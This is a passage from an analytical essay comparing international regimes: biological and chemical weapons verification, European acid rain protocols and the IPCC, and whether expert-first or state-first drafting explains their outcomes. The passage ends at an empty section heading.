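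In 2001 Tóth, who chaired this group too, offered a compromise text without brackets. The United States rejected it on 25 July, saying it would be ineffective. The US government also worried that secrets in its biodefence programme would be exposed, and US drug and biotechnology companies had the same fear about their own secrets. These objections are compatible, because an inspection could well expose a company's production methods and still miss a weapon. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake.

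The United States was not the only obstacle. Revill, Borrie and Lennane write that other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and that most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification". They doubt that the compromise would have done much to increase confidence in compliance. Borrie was a New Zealand diplomat at the time of the talks, and Lennane took part for Australia.

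### The working group since 2022

The members put verification back on the agenda only at their 2022 review conference, which created a working group on seven subjects, including scientific developments, compliance and finance (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

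By the end of the August 2026 session, 93.5% of the working group's draft was highlighted either green, for agreed wording, or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That percentage is a poor measure of how much the members would have to do. The draft would set up two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, but on verification it mainly describes what future discussions might cover.

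The group's last session is due to be held from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its mandate then expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding." Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would do better.

### What chemists and companies did before 1993

The chemical convention is state-first in its aim. Governments had settled that aim before most of the technical work began, because the biological convention obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The chemical convention's inspection rules have a more mixed origin, because technical work ran alongside the drafting from the start. A Geneva working group took up the subject in 1980, and delegates worked on a draft text from 1984.

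Nerve agents break down in soil and water, so an inspector may find only traces of the resulting compounds, and a government accused on that evidence will dispute the chemistry. Finnish chemists began working on this problem in 1973. Between 1977 and 1994, their project produced 22 volumes of methods and reference data and published them at the Geneva conference, according to the *Blue Book* of VERIFIN, the Helsinki institute that grew out of the project.

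The Finns also organised comparison tests, in which several laboratories analyse the same samples. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (1992) presented negotiators with the results of a test whose samples imitated those from a military site, less than three months before they finished the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) take samples, and at least two approved laboratories must analyse any that are sent away. According to the OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*, the Finnish procedures were to be the basis for accrediting those laboratories. The OPCW still tests laboratories before approving them.

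**Trial inspections.** In the mid-1980s negotiators agreed to divide chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to risk, and several countries then tried out inspections at their own factories. Inspectors visited pesticide plants and multi-purpose plants that made no scheduled chemical but could easily switch to one. Iraq was using such plants to make weapons at about the same time. Mathews (2008), in *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections*, says that by 1990 negotiators recognised a "verification gap". They closed part of it by extending routine inspection to a fourth category:

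| Category | Example | Risk as negotiators saw it | First inspections after the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | High | Within 180 days |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient and mustard-gas precursor | Significant | Within three years |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a common industrial chemical | Some | No fixed deadline |
| Other chemical plants | A multi-purpose pesticide factory | Left open | Not before the fourth year |

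For the last risk rating, the negotiators could not decide whether a laboratory making one gram of sarin a year was more dangerous than a factory that made thousands of tonnes of pesticide and could readily produce sarin. They left such comparisons to the future OPCW staff, who would have experience of real inspections. They also provided a simplified procedure for technical changes, much like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

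Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites. In 1984 the United States had proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at short notice, but by 1991 it was worried about its own secrets. The British exercises helped to show how a host could cover equipment or let inspectors choose rooms at random without making the visit useless. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this managed access, and it made challenge inspection acceptable to governments with secrets to protect.

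In September 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical companies from more than sixty countries to a conference in Canberra, where industry representatives publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons. Companies feared losing trade secrets and being linked to poison gas in the news, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality and requires routine inspections to intrude as little as possible. It is hard to trace particular clauses to the conference because companies had advised delegations before 1989. Its clearest effect was political, because a government could no longer easily claim that its industry would never accept inspectors.

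This preparation produced a treaty only after the Cold War had ended. Even then, the last disputes were political, and an Australian compromise draft in March 1992 sped up the final bargaining. Governments finished the text that September.

### How a challenge inspection works

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. Challenge inspections are for suspicions about any other place on a member's territory:

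1. A member sends a request, naming the site and the suspected violation.
2. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members.
3. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
4. It can negotiate over the boundary of the site and over access, but must let the team inside that boundary within 108 hours of its arrival.
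5. The team has up to 84 hours for the inspection, unless the inspected state agrees to more.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote to stop it, whereas the test-ban treaty requires council members to vote to allow an inspection. Yet no member state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may deter cheating, but governments may also fear accusing a rival and finding nothing, or provoking a request against themselves.

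### The chemical convention's record

Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of these stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal under international inspection, but the 72,000 tonnes do not include any undeclared weapons.

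Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. According to *VERIFIN at forty*, a speech by Finland's foreign minister (Tuomioja, 2013), VERIFIN was one of four laboratories that analysed the UN mission's samples from Syria. Syrian forces nevertheless continued to use chlorine and sarin. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN body that had been identifying the attackers, the OPCW's members voted in 2018 to give the job to the OPCW. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme, far more than his government had declared.

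Routine inspection also has gaps. Mathews reported in 2008 that inspectors had visited fewer than 1% of fourth-category plants in some countries, and that the OPCW's own staff considered the coverage inadequate.

The schedules were also slow to change. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet-trained chemist, revealed in September 1992 that Russia had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks, and published their structures in 2008. The OPCW's members did not list them until November 2019, the year after somebody used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The additions took effect in June 2020. Using these agents as weapons was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical meant for that purpose, but governments did not have to declare them until they were listed. The technical procedure produced a listing within two years of the Salisbury attack,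 and most of the earlier delay came from governments' preference not to draw attention to the recipes.

### Is biology simply harder to check?

A sceptic could reply that no amount of preparation would have given the biological convention similar inspections. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher whom Revill and colleagues quote, writes that biology "defies material accountancy-type verification methodologies", which inspectors use to track uranium or nerve-agent precursors.

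A tonne of nerve agent needs a roughly fixed tonnage of precursors, which somebody has to buy or make, whereas bacteria multiply. With enough nutrients, one gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would grow to just over a tonne in 20 hours. A country could therefore destroy its entire stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a vial. Disposable bioreactors, which let a factory change products quickly, have made the problem worse since the 1990s.

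A ban on chemical weapons, like one on biological weapons, had looked hard to verify. Trial inspectors found that a factory making nerve agents can closely resemble one making weedkiller. The negotiators settled for making a secret programme riskier and more expensive, rather than trying to account for every chemical.

Inspections in Iraq suggest that something similar is possible in biology. UN inspectors noticed that in 1988 the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed cultures. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and the evidence helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors needed four years, even with powers that only a defeated country would accept.

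Satellite images, trade databases and genetic analysis have improved since VEREX, and Revill and colleagues propose that a new group assess them. These tools would help most in investigating a suspicious outbreak and much less in proving that a country has no secret programme.

The technology therefore explains why the biological convention could not simply copy the chemical one, but not why governments dropped the automatic investigation of alleged attacks that Britain had proposed in 1969. Inspectors can examine victims and samples after an attack even if they counted nothing beforehand.

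VEREX does not show that expert work is useless in biology, because it met for only eight weeks in all and had two trial inspections to draw on, whereas work on chemicals had gone on for more than a decade. Biology also had no equivalent of the Canberra conference. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, thinks chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" about their role in making weapons, which drug companies did not share.

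VEREX also came twenty years too late to give its supporters much bargaining power. Governments that wanted a chemical ban had to accept inspectors as part of the same agreement, but a government that disliked the biological protocol could reject it and still keep the ban on biological weapons, which was already in force.

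## European acid rain and climate change

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution began as an unenforceable promise. Its members later added eight protocols, and Europe's sulphur emissions fell steeply. Climate scientists had defined their problem and proposed emission targets by 1988, before governments opened treaty talks, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. The climate regime's weaker record suggests that starting with experts is not enough to produce good rules.

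### A weak treaty between East and West

Power stations that burn coal and oil emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall as rain a thousand kilometres away. In 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén attributed the acidity of Scandinavian lakes and rivers to foreign emissions. Eleven western European countries then ran a joint study through the OECD. The study's 1977 report found that several of these countries, including Norway and Sweden, received most of their sulphur from abroad.

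Scientists had therefore defined the problem before governments negotiated, but the treaty grew out of East–West diplomacy. In 1975 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed pan-European conferences on energy, transport and the environment. Air pollution looked like the least sensitive subject for the two blocs to cooperate on. The Nordic countries wanted to freeze sulphur emissions and then cut them, but Britain and West Germany, which sent a lot of sulphur to their neighbours, refused. The convention contained no figures, and its members agreed only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible".

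It did give a permanent home to EMEP, a monitoring programme started in 1977. Governments reported their emissions, and stations across Europe measured sulphur in air and rain. Meteorological centres in Oslo and Moscow combined these data with weather records to calculate how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. People in the field called the resulting table the "blame matrix". Because there was one centre on each side of the Iron Curtain, neither bloc could easily dismiss the figures as the other's propaganda.

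### The flat 30% cut

West Germany switched from opposing emission cuts to supporting them in 1982, after alarming reports that its forests were dying. The forests did not collapse as predicted, so one of the most important political shifts in the regime's history was based partly on a scientific mistake.

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount it sent across its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The cross-border option suited the Soviet Union, which could meet it by reducing emissions near its western frontier. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

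The figure of 30% came from bargaining and had no basis in ecology. All 21 parties met it, and together they cut their emissions by more than half. Some would have done so anyway, such as France, which was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power. In *European Acid Rain: The Power of Tote-Board Diplomacy* (1993), the political scientist Marc Levy nevertheless credits the protocol with some influence, because it publicly showed which governments had made a commitment and embarrassed those that had not.

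### Critical loads

A critical load is the largest amount of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive, year after year, without significant harm according to present knowledge. For acid rain, it depends mainly on the soil. Suppose weathering rock in a Swedish forest releases enough minerals each year to neutralise the acid from 7 kg of sulphur per hectare, and loggers remove timber containing minerals that would have neutralised the acid from 1 kg. The critical load is then 6 kg of sulphur per hectare a year. A soil over limestone might tolerate 40 kg.

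Now apply a uniform 30% cut to both places, with invented figures for the sulphur they receive:

| Kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year | Forest on granite | Soil on limestone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical load | 6 | 40 |
| Sulphur received | 16 | 20 |
| Excess | 10 | 0 |
| Received after a 30% cut | 11.2 | 14 |
| Remaining excess | 5.2 | 0 |

The cut leaves the forest with almost twice the acid it can tolerate, while money goes to protecting limestone that was never in danger. Governments would do better to focus on the emissions that reach sensitive places. They accepted this principle in a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides, and national scientists then began mapping critical loads across Europe.

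A critical load still includes a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which damage counts. The mapmakers commonly chose a level that would protect 95% of the ecosystems in each map square, and so accepted possible damage to the other 5%.

### The RAINS model

The maps showed where deposition was too high. To work out who should cut, and by how much, negotiators relied on RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. American, Soviet and other scientific organisations had founded the institute in 1972 to work together across the Cold War divide, and its researchers began the acid rain project in the early 1980s. The model worked in four steps:

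1. It estimated each country's future emissions from its energy plans.
2. It listed the available controls, such as low-sulphur fuel and scrubbers that clean chimney gases, with their costs.
3. It used EMEP's calculations to find where the remaining sulphur would fall.
4. It compared that with the critical loads and searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target.

If governments agree to close 60% of the gap for the forest above, which receives 10 kg too much per hectare, deposition must fall by 6 kg per hectare. Cutting 100,000 tonnes in country A reduces deposition there by 1 kg and costs €50 million a year. The same cut in country B, which is farther away, reduces it by only 0.5 kg but costs €20 million a year. Each kilogram therefore costs €50 million through A and €40 million through B. If B can cut at most 400,000 tonnes, the cheapest plan gets 2 kg of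 the reduction from B (€80 million) and the other 4 kg from A (€200 million). The total is €280 million a year, compared with €300 million if A makes all the cuts. RAINS made this calculation for all of Europe at once.

Officials could run the RAINS model on a personal computer and test their own proposals. They also supplied and checked much of the data on their own countries, so they found it hard to disown the results. A task force of the convention compared RAINS with two models built in Britain, which reassured governments that the main findings did not depend on one team's assumptions.

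The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, set a separate emissions ceiling for each country. Governments started from a scenario from the RAINS model that closed 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition in 1990 and critical loads, because closing the whole gap was not feasible. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83% between 1980 and 2000, while Greece could emit more than it had in 1980. Britain accepted an 80% cut but obtained a deadline of 2010, which shows that a government could still bargain over the model's results.

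### Cleaner air and the Gothenburg Protocol

By the mid-2010s European countries emitted about 80% less sulphur than in 1990. The protocols were only partly responsible, because heavy industry collapsed in eastern Europe after 1989, Britain switched from coal to gas, and European Community law set its own limits for large power stations from 1988. But the critical-load approach clearly improved the rules, which at first had no numerical targets and later matched emission cuts to the damage they would prevent.

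The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the method to several pollutants. It set national ceilings for 2010 on emissions of sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which together cause acid rain, ground-level ozone and excess nitrogen in soil and water. A 2012 amendment set new reductions for 2020 and added fine particles, but it took effect only in 2019. Russia has never joined the protocol. In December 2023 the parties decided to revise it again. The revision talks cover methane, which helps to form ground-level ozone, and ammonia, which comes mostly from farms and has fallen much less than sulphur, among other subjects. Nitrogen still exceeds critical loads in more than half of Europe's ecosystem area.

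The EU's own laws now go further than the protocol. The European Commission's *EU air pollution continues to fall, but further action needed* (2026) finds the Union on track to meet its 2030 targets on the health effects of air pollution.

### Scientists propose climate targets, 1985 to 1988

On climate change, scientists went much further before governments took over. At the 1985 Villach meeting, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, suggested a panel to advise on climate policy. The following year, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. According to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, the group had only seven members, all with long scientific careers and links to national bureaucracies.

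The group supported two workshops in 1987. Participants in the second, in Bellagio, Italy, suggested limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade and calculated that this might require a 66% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. A member of the group then wrote the background paper for a conference in Toronto in June 1988, which drew 341 delegates, including the prime ministers of Canada and Norway. The conference's closing statement called for a 20% cut in emissions from 1988 levels by 2005.

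Public interest rose sharply at the same time. North America was having a hot, dry summer, and that month the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Congress he was 99% certain that the warming of the 1980s was not due to chance. Experts had now identified a problem and a target, and the public was paying attention, but no government had agreed to anything.

### Who wanted an intergovernmental panel

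Benedick, who was then preparing for the last round of ozone talks, describes the advisory group as small and "largely self-selected." In the summer of 1987 he recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science, much like the one being planned for ozone. He thought governments would put more trust in a larger and more varied group of scientists working under government auspices.

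His idea gained unexpected support from Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures. They expected it to give governments more control over the science, which was what environmental groups feared. Benedick thought both groups underestimated the scientists, most of whom he expected to resist political and commercial pressure. In 2005 he told the US Senate that experience had largely confirmed his hope.

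Benedick had a stake in defending his proposal, but he had no obvious reason to invent such awkward allies. The division inside the US government also fits his account. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were willing to begin work on a treaty, while the Department of Energy opposed action. All three could support an intergovernmental assessment, since it could lead to a treaty or postpone one.

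Historians disagree about who first proposed the IPCC. Some credit a letter from Tolba to the US secretary of state, while others point to conversations at the 1987 World Meteorological Congress. Several people may well have had the idea independently. The panel held its first session in November 1988, with delegates from thirty countries, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the following month.

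Governments gave the earlier experts a role in the IPCC, electing Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who had been prominent in the Villach process, as its first chairman. They also asked the panel to examine possible responses and elements of a future climate convention. But after the panel's first report in 1990, the General Assembly gave the work on policy responses to a separate negotiating committee, so experts lost the job of drafting options just as the bargaining began. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, describes the IPCC's task from then on as providing scientific and technical advice for the talks.

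### Line-by-line approval

An IPCC report passes through these stages:

1. Governments decide to produce a report and approve its outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among them.
3. The authors, whom the IPCC does not pay, assess published research. Other experts and governments comment on their drafts.
4. The authors write a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates go through it with them line by line until nobody maintains a strong objection.

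The authors keep control of the full report, and delegates may not put anything in the summary that the report does not support. Governments can therefore weaken or remove a finding more easily than they can invent one.

Approval gives governments a reason to learn the science. According to Hughes, officials who comment on a draft gain expertise and begin to see the result as partly their own. Their ministries also have to agree on a position before the session. A government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to argue in treaty talks that the sentence is unfounded.

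Governments can also soften a summary when they approve it. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording on the human contribution to warming, and the draft's "appreciable" became "discernible". Delegates' contacts with an American industry lobby also seemed to be delaying the session, and the IPCC afterwards restricted what outside groups could do during approval. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary because they feared the categories would prejudice the coming negotiations. The charts stayed in the longer report, which far fewer ministers read.

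Governments also nominate experts from a very uneven pool. Hughes notes that some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change still lack data, and that rich countries have historically hosted nearly all of the IPCC's technical staff. A scientifically careful report can therefore leave out questions that matter greatly to poor countries. Even so, designers of panels on biodiversity, chemicals and digital technology have looked to the IPCC as a model.

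### The fight over the next timetable

Since 2024, governments have failed six times to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports, on climate science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions. Some want all three in time for the second global stocktake, which will review collective progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement and end at a summit in late 2028, while others want at least one to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of a slower schedule.

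At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Reports ready for the 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
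| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Supporters of a slower pace say that developing countries need time to review the drafts, and that the IPCC should not arrange its work around a political event. The first argument has some merit. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so they would have about three years, compared with about four for the previous reports, including the pandemic. Also, only the climate science report would be out under any of the four options by June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase ends.

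The second point is weaker, because the IPCC exists to inform governments' decisions. Some advocates of delay also export oil and gas and would gain from a stocktake with less evidence about how to cut emissions. Small island states have the opposite interest, and one Pacific climate envoy called the delay a "travesty". An expert quoted in *Q&A* (Keating, 2026) warned that publishing after the stocktake would be a "major historical break" that opponents could use to weaken the Paris Agreement.

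The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest. The dispute over the timetable also blocked the budget, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the October meeting without a decision on either. At a resumed session on 4 December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A later Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026) describes the budget as partial. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate science group, said work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Skea had said in April that finishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

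### Stronger science, looser obligations

The IPCC has become steadily more certain that people are warming the planet, but governments have not matched this with stricter obligations:

| IPCC finding | Next major agreement | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1990: emissions will warm the planet, but the warming so far could be natural | Framework convention, 1992 | A non-binding aim for rich countries to return to 1990 emissions |
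| 1995: the evidence suggests a discernible human influence | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding cuts for industrial countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| 2013: a probability of at least 95% that humans caused most of the warming since 1951 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every government sets its own target and reports on it |

The Kyoto Protocol had the strictest form, with binding national cuts, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew in 2011, and developing countries had no targets. The Paris negotiators gave up binding cuts to include almost every country. IPCC reports helped establish the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, but no scientific body decides what each country must contribute.

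Better communication of the science would probably not have closed the gap. Rietig (2014), in *‘Neutral’ experts?*, interviewed officials and politicians from 26 countries, mainly about the talks of 2009 to 2011. The IPCC's findings had brought them closer to agreement on the need to act, but they interpreted the same findings to suit conflicting aims. Industrial countries wanted large developing countries to accept binding cuts, and developing countries replied that those who had caused most of the problem should act first. Experts were most likely to be useful if they approached a delegation before its government had fixed its position.

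The acid rain negotiators could use the RAINS model to find the cheapest way to protect a particular forest. A climate model can calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit without exceeding a given temperature, but dividing that amount among countries requires a judgement about past emissions, wealth and need. The IPCC's rules require its reports to be neutral on policy, so they can describe the consequences of different ways of sharing the effort but cannot recommend one.

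The agreements have achieved little so far, though emissions might have been higher without them. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. The 1990 figure was about 23 billion. Much of this year's drop is due to the conflict with Iran, which reduced oil use. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which is not yet enough for a lasting decline. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, to 43.3 billion tonnes. A UN report in October projected more warming than the previous year's edition had, and Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) attributes much of the change to the United States.

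The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Nearly all other governments remain in both, but staying in the Paris Agreement is easy for a government because it chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

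## Whether the order explains the outcomes

Scientists defined both the acid rain and the climate problem before governments negotiated, but only the acid rain rules did well. The table compares these two cases with the others. "Who drafted first" means whoever had drafted options by the day government delegates first met to agree on a text, and the dates are the years the treaties took effect.

| Case | Who defined the problem | Who drafted first | States bound | Standing expert body | Durability | Technical competence |
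|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Chemists | Governments | 1989 | Panels advise; governments can tighten limits by vote | High | High |
| Nuclear plan of 1946 | Governments | Five US consultants | Never | None | None | Untested |
| Nuclear safeguards | Governments | Governments | 1970 | IAEA staff and advisers propose; board decides | High | Mixed: missed hidden plants |
| Radiation limits | Radiologists | Radiologists | By national law | Commission revises its own advice | High | High |
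| Test ban | Governments | Seismologists, for the monitoring | Not in force | Monitoring staff | Low | High |
| TCP/IP | Engineers | Engineers | Never | IETF revises its own standards | High | High, but slow repairs |
| OSI | Engineers and firms | National delegations | Purchasing rules only | ISO committees | Low | Mixed |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists | Biologists | By grant conditions, 1976 | NIH committee advises; director decides | High | High after early corrections |
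| Cartagena Protocol | Governments | Governments | 2003 | Temporary groups | Mixed | Mixed |
| Biological weapons | Governments | Governments | 1975 | None | High | Low |
| Chemical weapons | Governments | Governments, with chemists working alongside | 1997 | OPCW staff and scientific advisers | High | High for declared weapons |
| Acid rain | Scientists | Governments | 1983; first cuts 1987 | Monitoring centres and modellers | High | High from 1994 |
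| Climate | Scientists | Scientists, for the targets | 1994; first cuts 2005 | IPCC assesses but may not recommend | Mixed | Strong science, weak limits |

OSI is hard to classify because its official delegates were engineers. Experts drafted first in six of the other twelve cases, and governments did in the remaining six. Three cases in each group did well on both measures: radiation limits, TCP/IP and recombinant DNA among the expert-first cases, and ozone, chemical weapons and acid rain among the state-first cases.

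Two defensible changes in labeling would break this tie. Ozone becomes an expert-first case if defining the problem counts for more than drafting. The 1946 plan becomes state-first if consultants whose aim came from governments were doing governments' work. With both changes, four of six expert-first cases succeed, compared with two of six state-first cases, an apparent two-to-one advantage.

Other entries are also open to dispute. Finnish chemists began work on detecting nerve agents before any draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, and the drafters of Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably chose words that fitted what inspectors already did. The test ban would score much better on durability if one counted the near-total halt in testing.

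None of the three expert-first successes in the table needed a treaty. A country gains from a safe dose limit or a working network whatever its rivals do, and the NIH could attach its rules to grants. Experts also drafted first in three cases that did need a treaty. Governments rejected the 1946 plan, have not brought the test ban into force, and accepted much weaker climate obligations than the scientists had proposed. Ozone would be the exception if it is counted as expert-first.

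### Four close comparisons

| Pair | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP and OSI | Technical problem; years; engineers on both sides | Number of parties to satisfy; American research money; control of a working network |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Negotiating forum; many of the governments; governments set the aim | The science; the date; technical preparation; industry's attitude |
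| Acid rain and climate | Pollution that crosses borders; scientists defined the problem; a weak first treaty | Cost of cuts; number of countries; whether a model could say who should cut |
| 1946 plan and 1970 committee | Nuclear technology; the need to tell peaceful from military use | Ambition; who would face inspection; practical experience; superpower interests |

Engineers were on both sides of the Internet comparison, so it doesn't test whether starting with experts or with states affects the outcome. It is better evidence that a design improves when fewer parties can insist on their own option.

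The biological and chemical weapons conventions are a more informative comparison because governments set the aim first in both. The opening order therefore cannot explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors. The end of the Cold War can't be the whole explanation, because later talks on biological inspections still failed. The remaining explanations are technical preparation and the greater difficulty of verifying a ban on biological weapons, but comparing the two conventions can't show how much each mattered.

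The climate regime, which began with expert targets, did worse than the acid rain regime. This is a difficulty for the view that experts should go first, but it doesn't show that the early targets did any harm, because nearly every economic activity emits carbon dioxide, which makes emissions harder to cut.

The nuclear pair is probably the weakest test of the four, although it appears to strongly favor starting with governments. The order and the ambition changed together. The 1946 plan would have bound both superpowers, while the committee of 1970 wrote rules mainly for countries that the superpowers wanted to keep from getting nuclear weapons. Stalin would probably have disliked the 1946 plan just as much if diplomats had drafted it.

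### Substitutes and incentives

The economist Scott Barrett offers the most developed alternative to explanations based on who went first. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must achieve broad participation, compliance and a large change in behaviour together. Negotiators can easily get one by giving up another. The 1992 climate convention had almost every country as a member and perfect compliance because it did not require any country to cut emissions.

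In Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol managed all three through its design. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members, and rich countries pay for developing countries' conversion. The threat to cut off trade was enough, and members never had to carry it out. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but its government could cancel out this penalty by insisting on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to join.

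Incentives explain the outcomes in the table better than whether experts or states went first. They explain why radiation limits and TCP/IP spread without a treaty, and why methyl bromide was so much harder to control than CFCs. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives states an incentive to join by restricting trade with non-members. Barrett's argument explains less about technical competence. Governments joined the biological weapons ban because it required little of them, which is no reason to expect its rules to detect violations.

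Cutting CFCs looked hard before the Montreal Protocol, so the simpler claim that it was easy because substitutes were cheap gets the timing wrong. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two expert studies from 1979. RAND estimated that American CFC use could be cut by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Yet the protocol's members cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in its first 15 years. Barrett himself says that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

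Companies found many of those substitutes after governments had agreed to halve CFC use. They then had a pressing reason to send good engineers to the protocol's technology panel, because its working groups could solve problems that even the largest firms could not solve alone. Companies were under no such pressure at the time of the 1979 studies. For this kind of expertise, at least, the useful advice came after governments had committed to act.

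### A leading state, few parties and rivalry

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes much of the difference between the two protocols to the United States, which expected to gain far more than it spent under the Montreal Protocol and to lose under Kyoto. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, adds that US producers had a commercial reason to want common rules. After the American ban on CFC spray cans, they complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage.

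But the United States also backed the 1946 plan, and its official purchasing policy favoured OSI. The Cartagena Protocol and the first sulphur protocol went ahead without the United States. The statistical evidence is also mixed. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two data sets, of 14 and 23 regimes, in which specialists scored each regime's features and results. In the smaller set, regimes changed behaviour more when the states pushing for action had the advantage in power, with an average partial correlation of 0.40 (1 would be a perfect match). In the larger set, the correlation between such an advantage and compliance was −0.17. From the table's cases, I think a powerful state can stop a regime more reliably than it can make one work, as the American refusals of the biological protocol and the test ban suggest.

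Having few participants also helps. Grundmann cites Falkner's finding that five chemical firms in four countries dominated world CFC production. TCP/IP's designers had one customer, and American biologists had one main funder. But the 1946 plan failed even though it depended chiefly on two governments, and the acid rain regime succeeded with dozens of members. Those left out of a small group may also reject its agreement. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the political scientist Matthew Paterson recalls that five countries drafted the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009. Countries that had not taken part rejected it as illegitimate.

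Security rivalry explains the failure of 1946 much better than the order of drafting does. Rivals can still accept intrusive rules, though they can also abandon them later over an unrelated dispute. Acid rain monitoring had a centre on each side of the Iron Curtain. Under START I, the treaty that cut the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons, each side could keep inspectors at certain missile plants around the clock, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Its successor, New START, also had good verification, but Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

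### High compliance and shallow promises

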